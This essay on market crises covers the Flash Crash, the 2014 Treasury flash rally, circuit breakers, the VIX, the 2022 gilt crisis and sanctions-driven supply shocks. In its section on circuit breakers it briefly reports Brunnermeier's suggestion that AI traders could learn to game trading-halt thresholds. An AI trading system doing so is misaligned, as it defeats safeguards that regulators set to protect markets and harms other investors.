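The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after twelve days (SEC, 2010) and a full report after almost five months. They traced the crash to the fund's order, which reached a market with few willing buyers. The futures exchange objected that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day.

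*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used confidential records of every E-mini trade to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how much each one traded and held. Sixteen belonged to the most active high-frequency traders, who did about a third of the trading in the three days before the crash but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund's order was more than ten times what the two groups together were willing to hold. The exchange had instead compared the order with the day's volume, the same misleading measure that the fund's program used.

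On ordinary days, prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought. The relationship between their holdings and prices was the same during the crash, although shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further. In an early draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. In a 2014 version, they said the traders had contributed by demanding to trade ahead of others. In the abstract of the published paper, from 2017, they say only that the traders' trading pattern did not change.

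That last finding is less reassuring than it sounds. A supervisor who had watched the high-frequency traders for unusual behaviour would have seen little, because they were doing what they always did. (Their programs followed rules that people had written, unlike later trading programs that learn.)

Others doubted that the fund's order had caused the crash. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, so it could not have pushed the price down. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken, which would have kept buyers in the share market from helping.

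In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of a form of manipulation called spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* had said in 2010 that there was no manipulation. On the day of the crash, Sarao kept close to $200 million of sell orders just above the market price, and his program moved them away whenever the price came near. At times they made up more than a fifth of all the sell orders in the E-mini.

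Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, so no court had to decide whether he caused the crash. He had switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used it on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the trading and concluded that, because the market was so fragile, the fund's order was enough to explain the crash, and that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused it. He may still have helped scare buyers away earlier in the afternoon.

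Researchers still disagree about how much each of these factors mattered. None had caused a crash on its own before. The fund company had sold 75,000 contracts once before, for example, but over more than five hours. Explaining the crash therefore requires showing how the factors combined, and such combinations are hard to foresee in a system with the interactive complexity that Perrow described.

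### Twelve minutes on 15 October 2014

A Treasury note pays fixed interest, so when its price rises, its yield falls, meaning a lower return for someone who buys it today. On the morning of 15 October 2014 the price rose sharply and then fell back, which is why people call the episode a flash rally.

At 8:30 a.m. the government published retail sales figures that were slightly weaker than expected. In a joint report nine months later, staff at the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies estimated that a surprise of this size would normally lower the ten-year yield by two basis points. The yield fell by eleven basis points in twenty-five minutes.

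The stranger move came an hour later, with no news. The yield fell from 2.02% at 9:33:19 to 1.86% at 9:39:39, and by 9:44:35 it was back at 1.99%. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year note by roughly 1.4%, which is ordinary for a share but large for American government debt. Over the whole day the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, all with major policy announcements.

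The investigators had better data than their predecessors in 2010. They could identify the firms behind trades and orders on the main platforms, to the millisecond, and they compared the day with sixteen others. They then worked through the possible causes:

- **Investors changing their bets.** Many hedge funds and other investors had bet on rising interest rates and were closing those bets that month, which pushed yields down. But holdings changed only modestly during the twelve minutes.
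- **One very large trade.** Several large trades took place before the plunge, but other days had trades as large, and the investigators found no sign that any of them directly caused it.
- **Missing sellers and buyers.** The quantity of orders waiting near the market price was about a fifth of normal, while volume was six to ten times normal. Automated trading firms kept quoting close to the market price but for smaller amounts. Banks quoted worse prices, and for a time offered almost nothing for sale.
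- **Faulty or odd trading.** A flood of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange's computers just before the plunge, and some firms traded with themselves. The investigators could not say whether either mattered.

The investigators found no single cause. The shortage of orders helps to explain why the price could move so far, but not why it rose at 9:33 or turned at 9:39. They also had no data on dealers' trades with their customers, interest rate swaps or options, so a cause may lie in those markets. In *Retrospective*, written for the Federal Reserve five years later, Harkrader and Puglia (2020) examined the market for mortgage bonds on the same day.

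The platforms on which banks and trading firms exchange Treasury notes had no circuit breakers, and trading continued throughout. The yield still recovered, and the exchanges cancelled no trades.

### How a trading pause works

In slides published in May 2010, the SEC (2010) dated the E-mini's rebound to the five-second pause in trading. But the Treasury market turned round in 2014 without a pause, so the E-mini might have rebounded without one too.

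The pause in May 2010 probably helped, because it stopped a self-reinforcing chain of forced sales when almost no buy orders were left and gave buyers time to come back. The exchange's computer stops all trades for a few seconds if the waiting stop orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts.

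The pause worked without anyone at the exchange needing to know about the fund's order or about Sarao, and it would have worked even if they had been wrong about both. But the people who designed the safeguard years earlier had understood one specific risk, that stop orders can set one another off.

Regulators soon extended the idea to individual shares. From June 2010, a share in the S&P 500 stopped trading for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing this rule with moving price bands. For most large shares, the band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price over the previous five minutes, and it is twice as wide in the last twenty-five minutes of the day. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for fifteen seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. All trading in shares also stops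 for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. If it falls by 20%, the market closes for the day.

### When circuit breakers fail

A circuit breaker can cause the fall it is supposed to prevent. If traders expect the market to close when prices have fallen 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to hurry once the fall reaches 5% or 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

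Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing have shown how an approaching trading halt could push prices down even without panic. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimists to hold shares. Borrowers cannot reduce their positions if bad news arrives during a halt, so the optimists sell as a halt comes nearer. The pessimists then set the price, which falls, making a halt more likely.

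China provided the best-known example. In January 2016 its exchanges began pausing trading for fifteen minutes when a leading share index moved by 5%, and closing for the day when it moved by 7%. On the first day, 4 January, the index reached both limits. On 7 January it reached the first about thirteen minutes after the opening, and the second within a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The authorities dropped the rule that night.

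Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, including a weakening currency, so this is not proof. American shares reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, and on none of them did they go on to reach 13%. The wider gap between the American limits may have helped, since a trader who has just sat through one halt doesn't have to worry about the next one straight away. (Brunnermeier raises the further possibility that AI traders could learn to game such thresholds.)

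Trading halts can also fail because they stop one part of a market while connected parts keep going. American markets opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day, an average of almost three each.

Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Their prices normally stay close to the value of the basket because trading firms buy a fund when it is cheap and sell the shares it holds. That morning many shares had not opened or had stopped trading, so the firms could not work out what the baskets were worth or sell the shares in them. The firms pulled back from buying, and the funds' prices fell until they hit their own price limits and trading in the funds stopped as well. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly lost about a quarter of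 its value, while the index itself was down little more than 5%.

The price bands had worked as intended for each security, but their designers had not foreseen how hundreds of separate halts would affect one another. The E-mini pause had been simpler because it stopped the one market that the others followed. Regulators and exchanges learned from this failure, and in 2017 exchanges changed the procedure for restarting trading after a halt.

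### The VIX on 5 August 2024

Circuit breakers depend on prices, and people deciding whether to intervene often rely on a single number that summarizes many prices, such as the VIX. Newspapers call the VIX Wall Street's fear gauge because it uses the prices of options, which investors buy partly as insurance against a fall, to estimate how much the S&P 500 will fluctuate over the next thirty days.

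On 5 August 2024, after weak American employment figures and a rise in Japanese interest rates, Japan's main share index fell by 12%. Before the New York market opened, the VIX jumped from 23 to almost 66, a level it had reached only in the crises of 2008 and 2020. Yet the S&P 500 lost only 3% that day, and the VIX closed below 39.

The calculation explains most of the difference. Leaving out interest and a small correction, the VIX for options that expire in T years is 100 × σ, where

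σ² = (2/T) × Σ (ΔK/K²) × Q(K).

K is an option's strike price, the index level at which the holder may buy or sell, and ΔK is the gap between neighbouring strikes. Q(K) is the midpoint between the best offer to buy the option and the best offer to sell it, which the formula uses as the option's price even if no one has traded at that price.

Suppose dealers will buy an option at $1.00 and sell it at $1.20, so the midpoint is $1.10. Early in the morning, when few people are trading, cautious dealers raise their selling price to $4.00 and keep their buying price at $1.00. The midpoint rises to $2.50, and the option's contribution to σ² more than doubles, although nobody has paid more for it. The formula also gives extra weight to options with low strikes, which protect against a large fall and which few people trade at that hour.

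Karamfil Todorov and Grigory Vilkov gave this explanation in a Bank for International Settlements bulletin that October. They attributed much of the jump to wider bid-ask spreads, and pointed out that VIX futures, which are traded directly, unlike the index, had risen far less. The VIX had therefore partly measured dealers' reluctance to quote prices early in the morning, and it was a mistake to read it as fear on the scale of 2008.

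That morning, the economist Jeremy Siegel called for an emergency cut of three-quarters of a percentage point in American interest rates. The Federal Reserve waited for its scheduled meeting in September. By the end of that week, the S&P 500 was almost back to the previous Friday's level.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The 2010 investigation took so long partly because investigators had to assemble records from many exchanges and firms. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to track every order in American shares and share options from the moment someone placed it. The database works, but the authorities have spent the past two years making it smaller.

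The main reason is cost. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. By 2025 the annual cost was over $248 million, and in July of that year a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing the cost. Cuts have since reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

Some of the savings come from keeping less data. The database once held records for six years. In 2025 the SEC reduced this to five, as Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) reports, and stopped requiring a provisional version of the linked records the day after each trade unless a regulator asks for one. The final version is due five days after the trade, so the database can help people explain a crash but not stop one. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to delete everything older than three years.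 The database also no longer collects investors' personal details.

In April the SEC asked the public for views on fundamental questions about the database, including its purpose. The exchanges replied that there was "no realistic fallback", according to Corso (2026) in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to keep the database but take direct control of it, using money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC had concluded the database was still necessary but hard to run with 29 owners.

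Three years may be too short for events like these. The authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues published the final version of their paper after seven. But this database would not have helped much in either case, because it does not cover futures, where the crash began. It does not cover Treasury notes either, and dealers have reported their trades in those to a separate system since 2017. Someone investigating another crash that spread from futures to shares would still have to combine records from different regulators.

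## The British government bond crisis of 2022

The Flash Crash was over before any official could act, but in September 2022 the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, had five days between the first warnings about a group of pension investment funds and when many of them expected to start collapsing. The Bank did not regulate these funds and had never stress-tested them, but it prevented the collapse by offering, for thirteen days, to buy government bonds.

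### Why pension schemes borrowed

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, whatever its investments earn. Suppose a scheme has to pay £100 in forty years. If safe investments earn 3% a year, it needs about £31 today (100 ÷ 1.03⁴⁰). If they earn 2%, it needs about £45. So when interest rates fall by one percentage point, the cost of the promise rises by almost half.

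Long-term British government bonds, called gilts, protect a scheme against this because their prices also rise when interest rates fall. But in August 2021 more than 40% of schemes had too few assets to cover their promises. They hoped to close the gap by investing in shares, which tend to earn more than gilts, and borrowing let them hold both.

Liability-driven investment, or LDI, means choosing investments whose value moves with what a pension scheme owes. British schemes had more than £1 trillion in LDI strategies by 2022, according to a letter to Parliament from the Bank's deputy governor, Cunliffe (2022). The law lets schemes borrow only to cover a temporary shortage of cash, so many put money into separate LDI funds, which borrowed to buy gilts. The usual loan was a repo, in which a fund sells a gilt to a bank and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. If the gilt loses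 value in the meantime, the bank makes a margin call.

### One fund, from loan to forced sale

Cunliffe's example is a fund with leverage of 2, meaning its assets are worth twice its capital. The fund has £50 million from pension schemes, borrows another £50 million and buys gilts. Then yields rise and gilt prices fall by 30%.

| £ million | Gilts | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
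| At the start | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| After prices fall by 30% | 70 | 50 | 20 | 3.5 |
| If the schemes pay in 15 | 70 | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| If the fund sells 30 of gilts | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

The fund can return to its original leverage if the schemes pay in £15 million. If they can't pay in time, it has to sell £30 million of gilts, more than two-fifths of its remaining gilts.

In general, a fund that starts with leverage L and restores it by selling has to sell L − 1 pounds of gilts for every pound it loses. If many funds do this at once, the price falls again. Suppose that each pound of sales takes *k* pounds off the value of the gilts the funds still hold. A first loss of *x* then grows to

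x + k(L − 1)x + [k(L − 1)]²x + … = x ÷ (1 − k(L − 1)).

If *k* is a quarter, funds with leverage of 2 end up losing a third more than their initial loss, and funds with leverage of 4 end up losing four times their initial loss. At leverage of 5, each round of losses is as large as the last, and the selling stops only when the funds run out of gilts or somebody else buys them.

Most of the pension schemes behind the funds were better off after yields rose, because the cost of their pension promises fell by more than the value of their assets. The funds could still run out of capital, as Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) explain in *Fire sales of safe assets*. Suppose a scheme has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. If it borrowed £50 itself and gilts fell by 20%, it would still have £120 of gilts against £50 of debt. If it instead put £30 into an LDI fund that borrowed £120, and kept the other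 £70 elsewhere, the same fall would wipe out the fund's capital. The scheme could rescue the fund with the £70, but the bank demands its money immediately, and the scheme's trustees may have to approve the payment first.

This problem was worst for pooled funds, which invest for many small schemes at once. They typically had more than twenty investors, each with its own trustees and a reason to wait and see whether the others would pay first. In the week after the crisis began, pooled funds sold about 12 percentage points more of their gilts than comparable funds with a single investor.

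### 23 to 28 September

On Friday 23 September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large unfunded tax cuts in the "mini-budget". Yields on long-term gilts rose by 30 basis points that day, and LDI managers told the Bank they were worried about what would happen if yields kept rising.

On Monday the thirty-year yield rose again, by about 50 basis points, and the managers' warnings became more serious. Taken at face value, they implied that the funds would soon have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts, in a market where about £12 billion of them changed hands on an average day. Some funds had already tried to sell and failed.

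On Tuesday morning yields fell a little, and it seemed the funds might be able to sell in a fairly orderly way. By evening the thirty-year yield had risen 67 basis points since the morning. Managers told the Bank that several funds would probably owe more than they owned and have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to them would then take the gilts held as collateral and sell those too.

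Bank staff worked through the night, and at 11 a.m. on Wednesday the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts every weekday until 14 October. The Treasury had agreed to cover any losses. The thirty-year yield, which had been as high as 5.1% that morning, dropped below 4%, as IFR reported in *LDI selling forces BoE to intervene in Gilt market*. By then LDI investors had faced about £66 billion of margin calls in five days, according to *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground.

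The Bank got most of this information by talking to people, which worked partly because there were few to talk to. Three firms made 70% of the LDI sector's gilt sales during the crisis, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*. But the managers who supplied the warnings also stood to gain from a rescue, and nobody could check their estimates overnight.

### The second wave

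In its first six auctions, the Bank bought only £3.7 billion of gilts, although investors offered it £10.4 billion. It refused to pay more than a set price because it wanted to act only as a buyer of last resort.

The managers meanwhile asked pension schemes for more capital. Many expected to sell most heavily in the week of 10 October, when they would know how much the schemes could pay. They also kept revising their plans, so the sales the Bank was preparing for kept changing. Much of what they wanted to sell was index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation. The Bank had heard about problems in this smaller market around 28 September, but it did not know whether the funds could avoid selling there. It had never bought index-linked gilts and had no working system for buying them, so its staff began building one in case it was needed.

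On Monday 10 October the Bank doubled its daily limit to £10 billion and widened the range of company bonds it would accept as collateral for loans to banks, so that banks could lend more to pension schemes and funds. The thirty-year yield on index-linked gilts still rose by 63 basis points that day, and before trading began on Tuesday the Bank announced that it would buy those gilts as well.

Pension industry figures asked the Bank of England to continue its bond purchases past the end of October. City A.M.'s *Bank of England warns of 'severe risks' to market stability* reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said on the evening of Tuesday 11 October that the funds had "three days" to sort themselves out. The purchases ended on Friday 14 October, as planned. The Bank had bought £12.1 billion of ordinary gilts and £7.2 billion of index-linked ones, about a fifth of the £90 billion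 its daily limits allowed. It had sold them all by January 2023, according to the Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools*.

### How much of the fall came from forced selling

The Bank could explain the mechanism almost at once. In her speech *Risks from leverage*, Breeden (2022), one of its executive directors, recalled spending the afternoon of 28 September telling journalists about a part of the pensions industry that most of their readers had never heard of. But it took until July 2024, when Pinter and colleagues first published their paper, to separate the effect of the forced selling from that of the tax cuts.

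Researchers compared gilts of similar maturity that traded within the same hour but differed in how much of each the liability-driven investment (LDI) funds had held at the start of September. News about taxes should affect two such gilts about equally. If the gilt the funds held more of fell further once they started selling, the difference measures how much the selling lowered its price. The funds held 43% of the gilts in the most exposed third of the market and less than 3% in the least exposed third.

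Before the mini-budget, the prices of gilts more and less exposed to forced selling moved together. By 27 September, that selling had made the more exposed gilts 6.9% cheaper than they would otherwise have been. Gilts with between ten and thirty years to run had fallen by about 15% in total, so forced selling explains roughly half of the fall. Pinter and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the tax cuts.

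Pinter and colleagues regard the 6.9% as a minimum, because forced sales of one gilt probably also push down the prices of others, which the comparison misses. But the comparison could also overstate the effect, because a gap can open between two similar gilts without the whole market moving. In that case, dividing 6.9 by 15 means little. They reply that the average gilt price followed their estimate of the gap closely through September and October. This is weaker support than it looks, because bad news about taxes both lowered gilt prices and led to forced selling, so the average price and the gap would have moved together anyway. "About half" is a reasonable but rough estimate.

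The same data show that hedge funds understood the fire sale but did not stop it. They had bet heavily on falling gilt prices, so they had plenty of money, and they didn't need a view on tax policy to see that some gilts were much cheaper than others almost identical to them. Yet 44% of their gilt purchases in the two weeks after the mini-budget came on the morning of 28 September, in the hours before the Bank's announcement. Anyone who bought long-term gilts that morning and sold them at the end of the day would have made about 40%. Pinter and colleagues suspect that the hedge funds were waiting for the price to reach its lowest point, and perhaps for the Bank to step in, though they call this evidence only indicative.

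### Why the purchases worked

Like the government with the stockpile of tin, the Bank could not be sure whether a price change was temporary. Only part of the fall in gilt prices was. Investors had good reason to pay less for the debt of a government that planned to borrow much more. If the Bank had tried to restore the old price, it would have been using public money to resist the part of the fall that was justified.

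The Bank of England didn't know how much each of the two causes had contributed to the fall in gilt prices, and it designed its purchases so that it didn't need to know. It bought only the kinds of gilt that the funds were dumping, refused offers above its set prices, and announced the date it would stop. These terms limited how much a mistake about the cause could cost and how long it could last.

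The Bank still had to understand the mechanism. Hauser, who ran the Bank's market operations, explained that lending to the funds, the obvious remedy for a shortage of cash, would have increased the leverage that was causing the trouble. Buying bonds let the funds repay debt. Lending to the pension schemes instead would have meant waiting for the same trustees to act. The deadline also helped, because it gave schemes a reason to approve payments quickly.

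Officials could also draw on earlier work that Tuesday night. An international working group had already written down principles and possible tools for dealing with failing markets, and the Bank of England found this work invaluable.

The gap that Pinter and colleagues measured vanished on 28 September, reopened to 7.8% by 11 October, and disappeared by the end of the month. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, and three days later his successor reversed many of the tax cuts, which would have raised gilt prices whatever the Bank did. The purchases clearly stopped the spiral in September, but the change of policy and the tens of billions of pounds that the funds had raised by then helped to end it for good.

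### The warnings before 2022

Critics asked why the authorities, who had known about the leverage for years, had not acted earlier. In 2017 the retailer Next told the Bank's regional agents that higher interest rates might force LDI funds to sell assets, although its representative thought the risk fairly low. In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, examined borrowing outside the banking sector and said that LDI leverage needed monitoring. The Pensions Regulator surveyed pension schemes about this leverage in 2019.

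Cunliffe replied that the move in yields went far beyond anything on record. The largest daily rise in the thirty-year yield since 2000 had been 29 basis points, and in September 2022 it twice rose by more than 35 in a day. The 2018 exercise had assumed a sudden rise of 100 basis points, which must have seemed harsh, but the yield rose by 160 in a few days. Cunliffe also said that the Bank had no power over the funds. One regulator supervised pension schemes, another supervised fund managers, and the funds were mostly based abroad.

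The first reply is fair, but the 2018 exercise had flaws beyond the size of the shock. It tested whether the largest users of derivatives among pension schemes could meet margin calls on those derivatives. In 2022 about 80% of the margin calls were on repo, by Bank Underground's estimate, and the worst-placed funds belonged to small schemes. The schemes had enough assets to meet the calls but no way to move the money within a day or two, and a test of whether their assets were sufficient would not have revealed that. Cunliffe confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the Bank had not stress-tested LDI funds, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

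The second reply is that understanding failed collectively. Several institutions each understood part of the situation, but none was responsible for combining what they knew.

People still disagree about the main lesson. Breeden blamed poorly managed leverage. Pinter and colleagues blame the barrier between scheme and fund, pointing out that even at the height of the crisis LDI debt was at most 15% to 20% of the assets of the schemes behind it. Life insurers are good evidence for their view, because they held similar assets and paid nearly £70 billion in margin calls on derivatives that quarter, but had borrowed on their own account and sold almost no gilts. In 2023 the Financial Policy Committee addressed both problems by recommending that LDI funds keep enough in reserve to survive a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points, and that schemes send them money faster.

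### Asking fifty firms what they would do

In June 2023 the Bank began the system-wide exploratory scenario, an experiment to find out how the rest of the system would behave in a crisis. It published the results in November 2024 and believes the exercise was the first of its kind anywhere (Bank of England, 2024). About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses. They accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts and over 90% of the leveraged LDI market.

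The Bank sent all the firms the same imaginary crisis, in which geopolitical tensions suddenly escalate, interest rates jump, the prices of risky assets drop, and a hedge fund goes bankrupt, all within ten working days. Each firm worked out what it would lose and how it would respond. The Bank added up the answers, examined how the firms' actions would interact, and ran a second round that took this into account. Unlike the American bank stress tests of 2009, the exercise did not judge whether individual firms were sound.

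It found that firms were often wrong about what other firms would do. Many funds planned to raise cash by borrowing more through repo. The banks they were counting on had the capacity to lend, but said they would tighten their terms, mostly refuse to lend more, and in some cases decline to renew existing loans. Each firm already knew its own plans, but nobody had compared them before the exercise.

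The gilt market held up in the scenario, with sales and purchases roughly in balance. Pension schemes sent money to their LDI funds in time, which they had failed to do in 2022. But some schemes raised that money by selling corporate bonds. Other firms that needed cash sold them too, and sellers far outnumbered buyers. Fixing the gilt market had moved some of the strain to the corporate bond market, and a regulator looking only at LDI funds would probably have missed this.

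The comfortable outcome for gilts is only a rough guide. Firms had weeks to think about what they would do in a crisis, and what they do on the day may differ. The Bank also acknowledges that other starting conditions would have produced other results. The finding that firms had mistaken expectations is more reliable, because they actually held those expectations at the time. The Bank also warned that some of the new resilience could fade, since many firms were holding larger reserves than the rules required.

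The Bank of England has since created a facility that can lend directly to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds if the gilt market breaks down again. It also plans to repeat the analysis as the system changes, which matters because information about fifty firms' intentions quickly goes out of date. Others want to apply similar methods elsewhere, and Brunnermeier has proposed stress tests for the failure of a widely used AI model.

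The Bank's second exercise, launched in December 2025, covers private markets, where investment funds buy companies outright or lend to them directly. Companies owned by such funds employ more than two million people in Britain, yet the Bank says that large gaps in the data make it hard to judge how this system would cope with a long recession. More than 40 firms agreed to take part. In June 2026 the Bank sent them a five-year scenario of a severe global recession, compared with the ten-day scenario in the first exercise (Bank of England, *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2026). It expects to publish the final results in early 2027.

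## Three government measures with unforeseen effects, 2018–2025

The Bank of England could ask fifty firms how they would behave in a crisis, but a government about to impose sanctions, take powers over a company or threaten a tariff can rarely do the same, because asking would warn people. In April 2018, American sanctions on a Russian aluminium company threatened the supply of raw material to European smelters. In autumn 2025, a Dutch order meant to protect the supply of simple chips led to a shortage of them, and an American tariff threat set off the largest wave of forced selling that crypto markets had seen. In all three cases the government's own measure started the disruption, whereas the Bank had stepped into a market that was already failing.

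### Governments and hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman are more confident about what governments can do with networks. In 2019 they argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out. They called this weaponized interdependence. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries banks' messages about international payments. American officials gained access to its records after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks after the European Union banned it from serving them.

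To use a hub this way, officials have to find it and have authority over it. They can meet both conditions without knowing which distant factories would stop if they used it.

### Rusal, 2018

On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and several companies, including Rusal, which made about 6% of the world's aluminium. Americans had to stop doing business with Rusal. Many foreigners stopped too, because the Treasury could punish them for large deals with the company, and because traders usually pay for aluminium in dollars, through banks that need access to the American financial system. The price of aluminium rose from about $2,000 a tonne to more than $2,700 in under two weeks.

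The more dangerous effect was on alumina, which smelters turn into aluminium. A smelter needs about two tonnes of it for every tonne of metal. Rusal owned a large alumina refinery at Aughinish, in the west of Ireland, and smelters with no connection to Deripaska depended on it. If a smelter runs out of alumina, it has to shut down its pots of molten metal, and restarting them can take months. Spare alumina was scarce because one of the world's largest refineries, in Brazil, was already running at half capacity after a dispute over pollution. The price of alumina passed $700 a tonne.

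Ron Knapp, who ran the aluminium industry's international association, told a London conference that the industry would suffer "disruption, distortion and damage", according to The National's *Sanctions on Russia put aluminium supplies on fast-track to collapse* (2018).

The Treasury had expected some disruption, since it had given companies until 5 June to wind down their dealings with Rusal. On 23 April, seventeen days after announcing the sanctions, it moved that deadline to 23 October, according to Akin Gump's *OFAC Issues General License Expanding and Extending Authorized Activities with RUSAL* (2018). Americans also no longer had to put the money they owed Rusal into blocked accounts (Cleary Trade Watch, 2018). Aluminium prices fell sharply. Officials needed little understanding to make this change. They didn't have to find out which smelters were short of alumina, because the new licence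 let all of them carry on buying.

The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, attributed the extension to "the impact on our partners and allies", in a statement quoted by Mining Journal. In *OFAC Issues General License Extending Wind Down Period for Rusal Dealings* (2018), the law firm Steptoe thought the administration had considered fears of a supply shock. Officials obviously knew that Rusal was a large producer and had accepted some cost to its customers. But they probably had not foreseen how quickly the sanctions would threaten European smelters, or they would have started with the longer deadline.

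The Treasury eventually won concessions from Deripaska, but that doesn't show that officials had planned the first seventeen days as a bargaining tactic. AL Circle's *U.S. again extends sanctions deadline for Rusal until January* (2018) reported that the Treasury extended the deadline several more times while it reviewed proposals to change who controlled the companies. Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70% to below 45%, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Rusal in January 2019. Threatening to impose sanctions in six months would also have put pressure on Deripaska, without frightening the smelters.

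The case supports half of what Farrell and Newman describe. American control over dollar payments made companies around the world drop Rusal within days, but a government that can see payments does not necessarily know how many weeks of alumina a French smelter has left.

This experience seems to have influenced later sanctions. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sanctioned a great many Russian companies but not Rusal. In April 2024 the American and British governments instead barred the main metal exchanges from accepting newly made Russian aluminium, which left Rusal free to sell directly to customers. Officials had other reasons for caution in 2022, including high energy prices, but they also had a recent example of what full sanctions would do.

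### The order at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips that switch and regulate electric current in cars, phones and vacuum cleaners. Its headquarters are in the Netherlands, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Its European factories make wafers, round slices of silicon that each carry many chips. Workers in Asia then cut the wafers into individual chips, test them and package them. The Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, told the lower house of parliament that China handled 70% of this work, and Malaysia and the Philippines the rest (Tweede Kamer, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, 2025).

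Karremans gave parliament an official timeline in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). On 18 September 2025 his ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign company he controlled. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites. On 30 September Karremans issued an order under a 1952 law that no minister had used before.

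The order required Nexperia to keep producing as usual and to get the minister's permission for important decisions, but the state did not take ownership of the company. On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to intervene. The court suspended Zhang the next day. On 4 October China's government restricted exports of Nexperia's chips.

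Most of the chips that began in European factories passed through China, so a measure aimed at one company disrupted car production on several continents. The company also split when its Chinese subsidiaries stopped taking instructions from headquarters. Headquarters stopped sending them wafers and said they had not paid. Honda had to suspend work at factories in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* (2026).

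Estimates of how much carmakers depended on Nexperia varied widely. The think tank Bruegel estimated that Nexperia met 40% of the European car industry's needs. *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban* (Crellin, 2025) gave a figure of 49% of the industry's electronic components. S&P Global (2025) estimated that Nexperia had about 5% of the world market for the basic car components it sells, and slightly more in Europe, and noted that other manufacturers made equivalents.

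These figures measure different things, and none of them shows how many car factories would stop or how soon, which was what mattered. A shortage of even a cheap part with many substitutes can stop a factory, because carmakers test and approve a replacement before using it, which often takes months.

### What the minister knew

Karremans said in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025), his written answers to a member of parliament, that he had recognised beforehand that the order was sensitive. He also said that officials had considered different scenarios and how likely each was. But when the member asked how he had assessed the risk that China would respond with export restrictions, he answered only that he had recognised the sensitivity and had quickly told the Chinese authorities that the order was not directed against them.

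The published record therefore doesn't show whether officials expected an export ban and accepted it, or thought it unlikely. The second explanation fits better with their behavior, because they designed the order so that Nexperia could keep exporting and hoped to keep the affair out of the news. Neither would make much sense if they had expected car factories to run short of chips within weeks.

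He also did not know that Nexperia's directors would go to court the next day, or that the judges, who usually took weeks to suspend an executive, would act so fast. In the debate, the opposition member Tom van der Lee argued that Karremans should have waited for the court, which removed the person causing the danger without a minister having to act against a Chinese company. Karremans replied that nobody had confirmed to him there would be a case, that the directors could withdraw it at any time, and that the court considers the company's interest, not the wider public interest.

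Both had a point. Karremans conceded that the court's ruling was more effective than his order, which could forbid Zhang to move patents but could not remove him from his job. But if Karremans had waited for the directors to bring a case and they never had, the patents might have been lost. His reasons for keeping the order in force after the ruling are weaker, since he could have issued another one if the directors had withdrawn their case.

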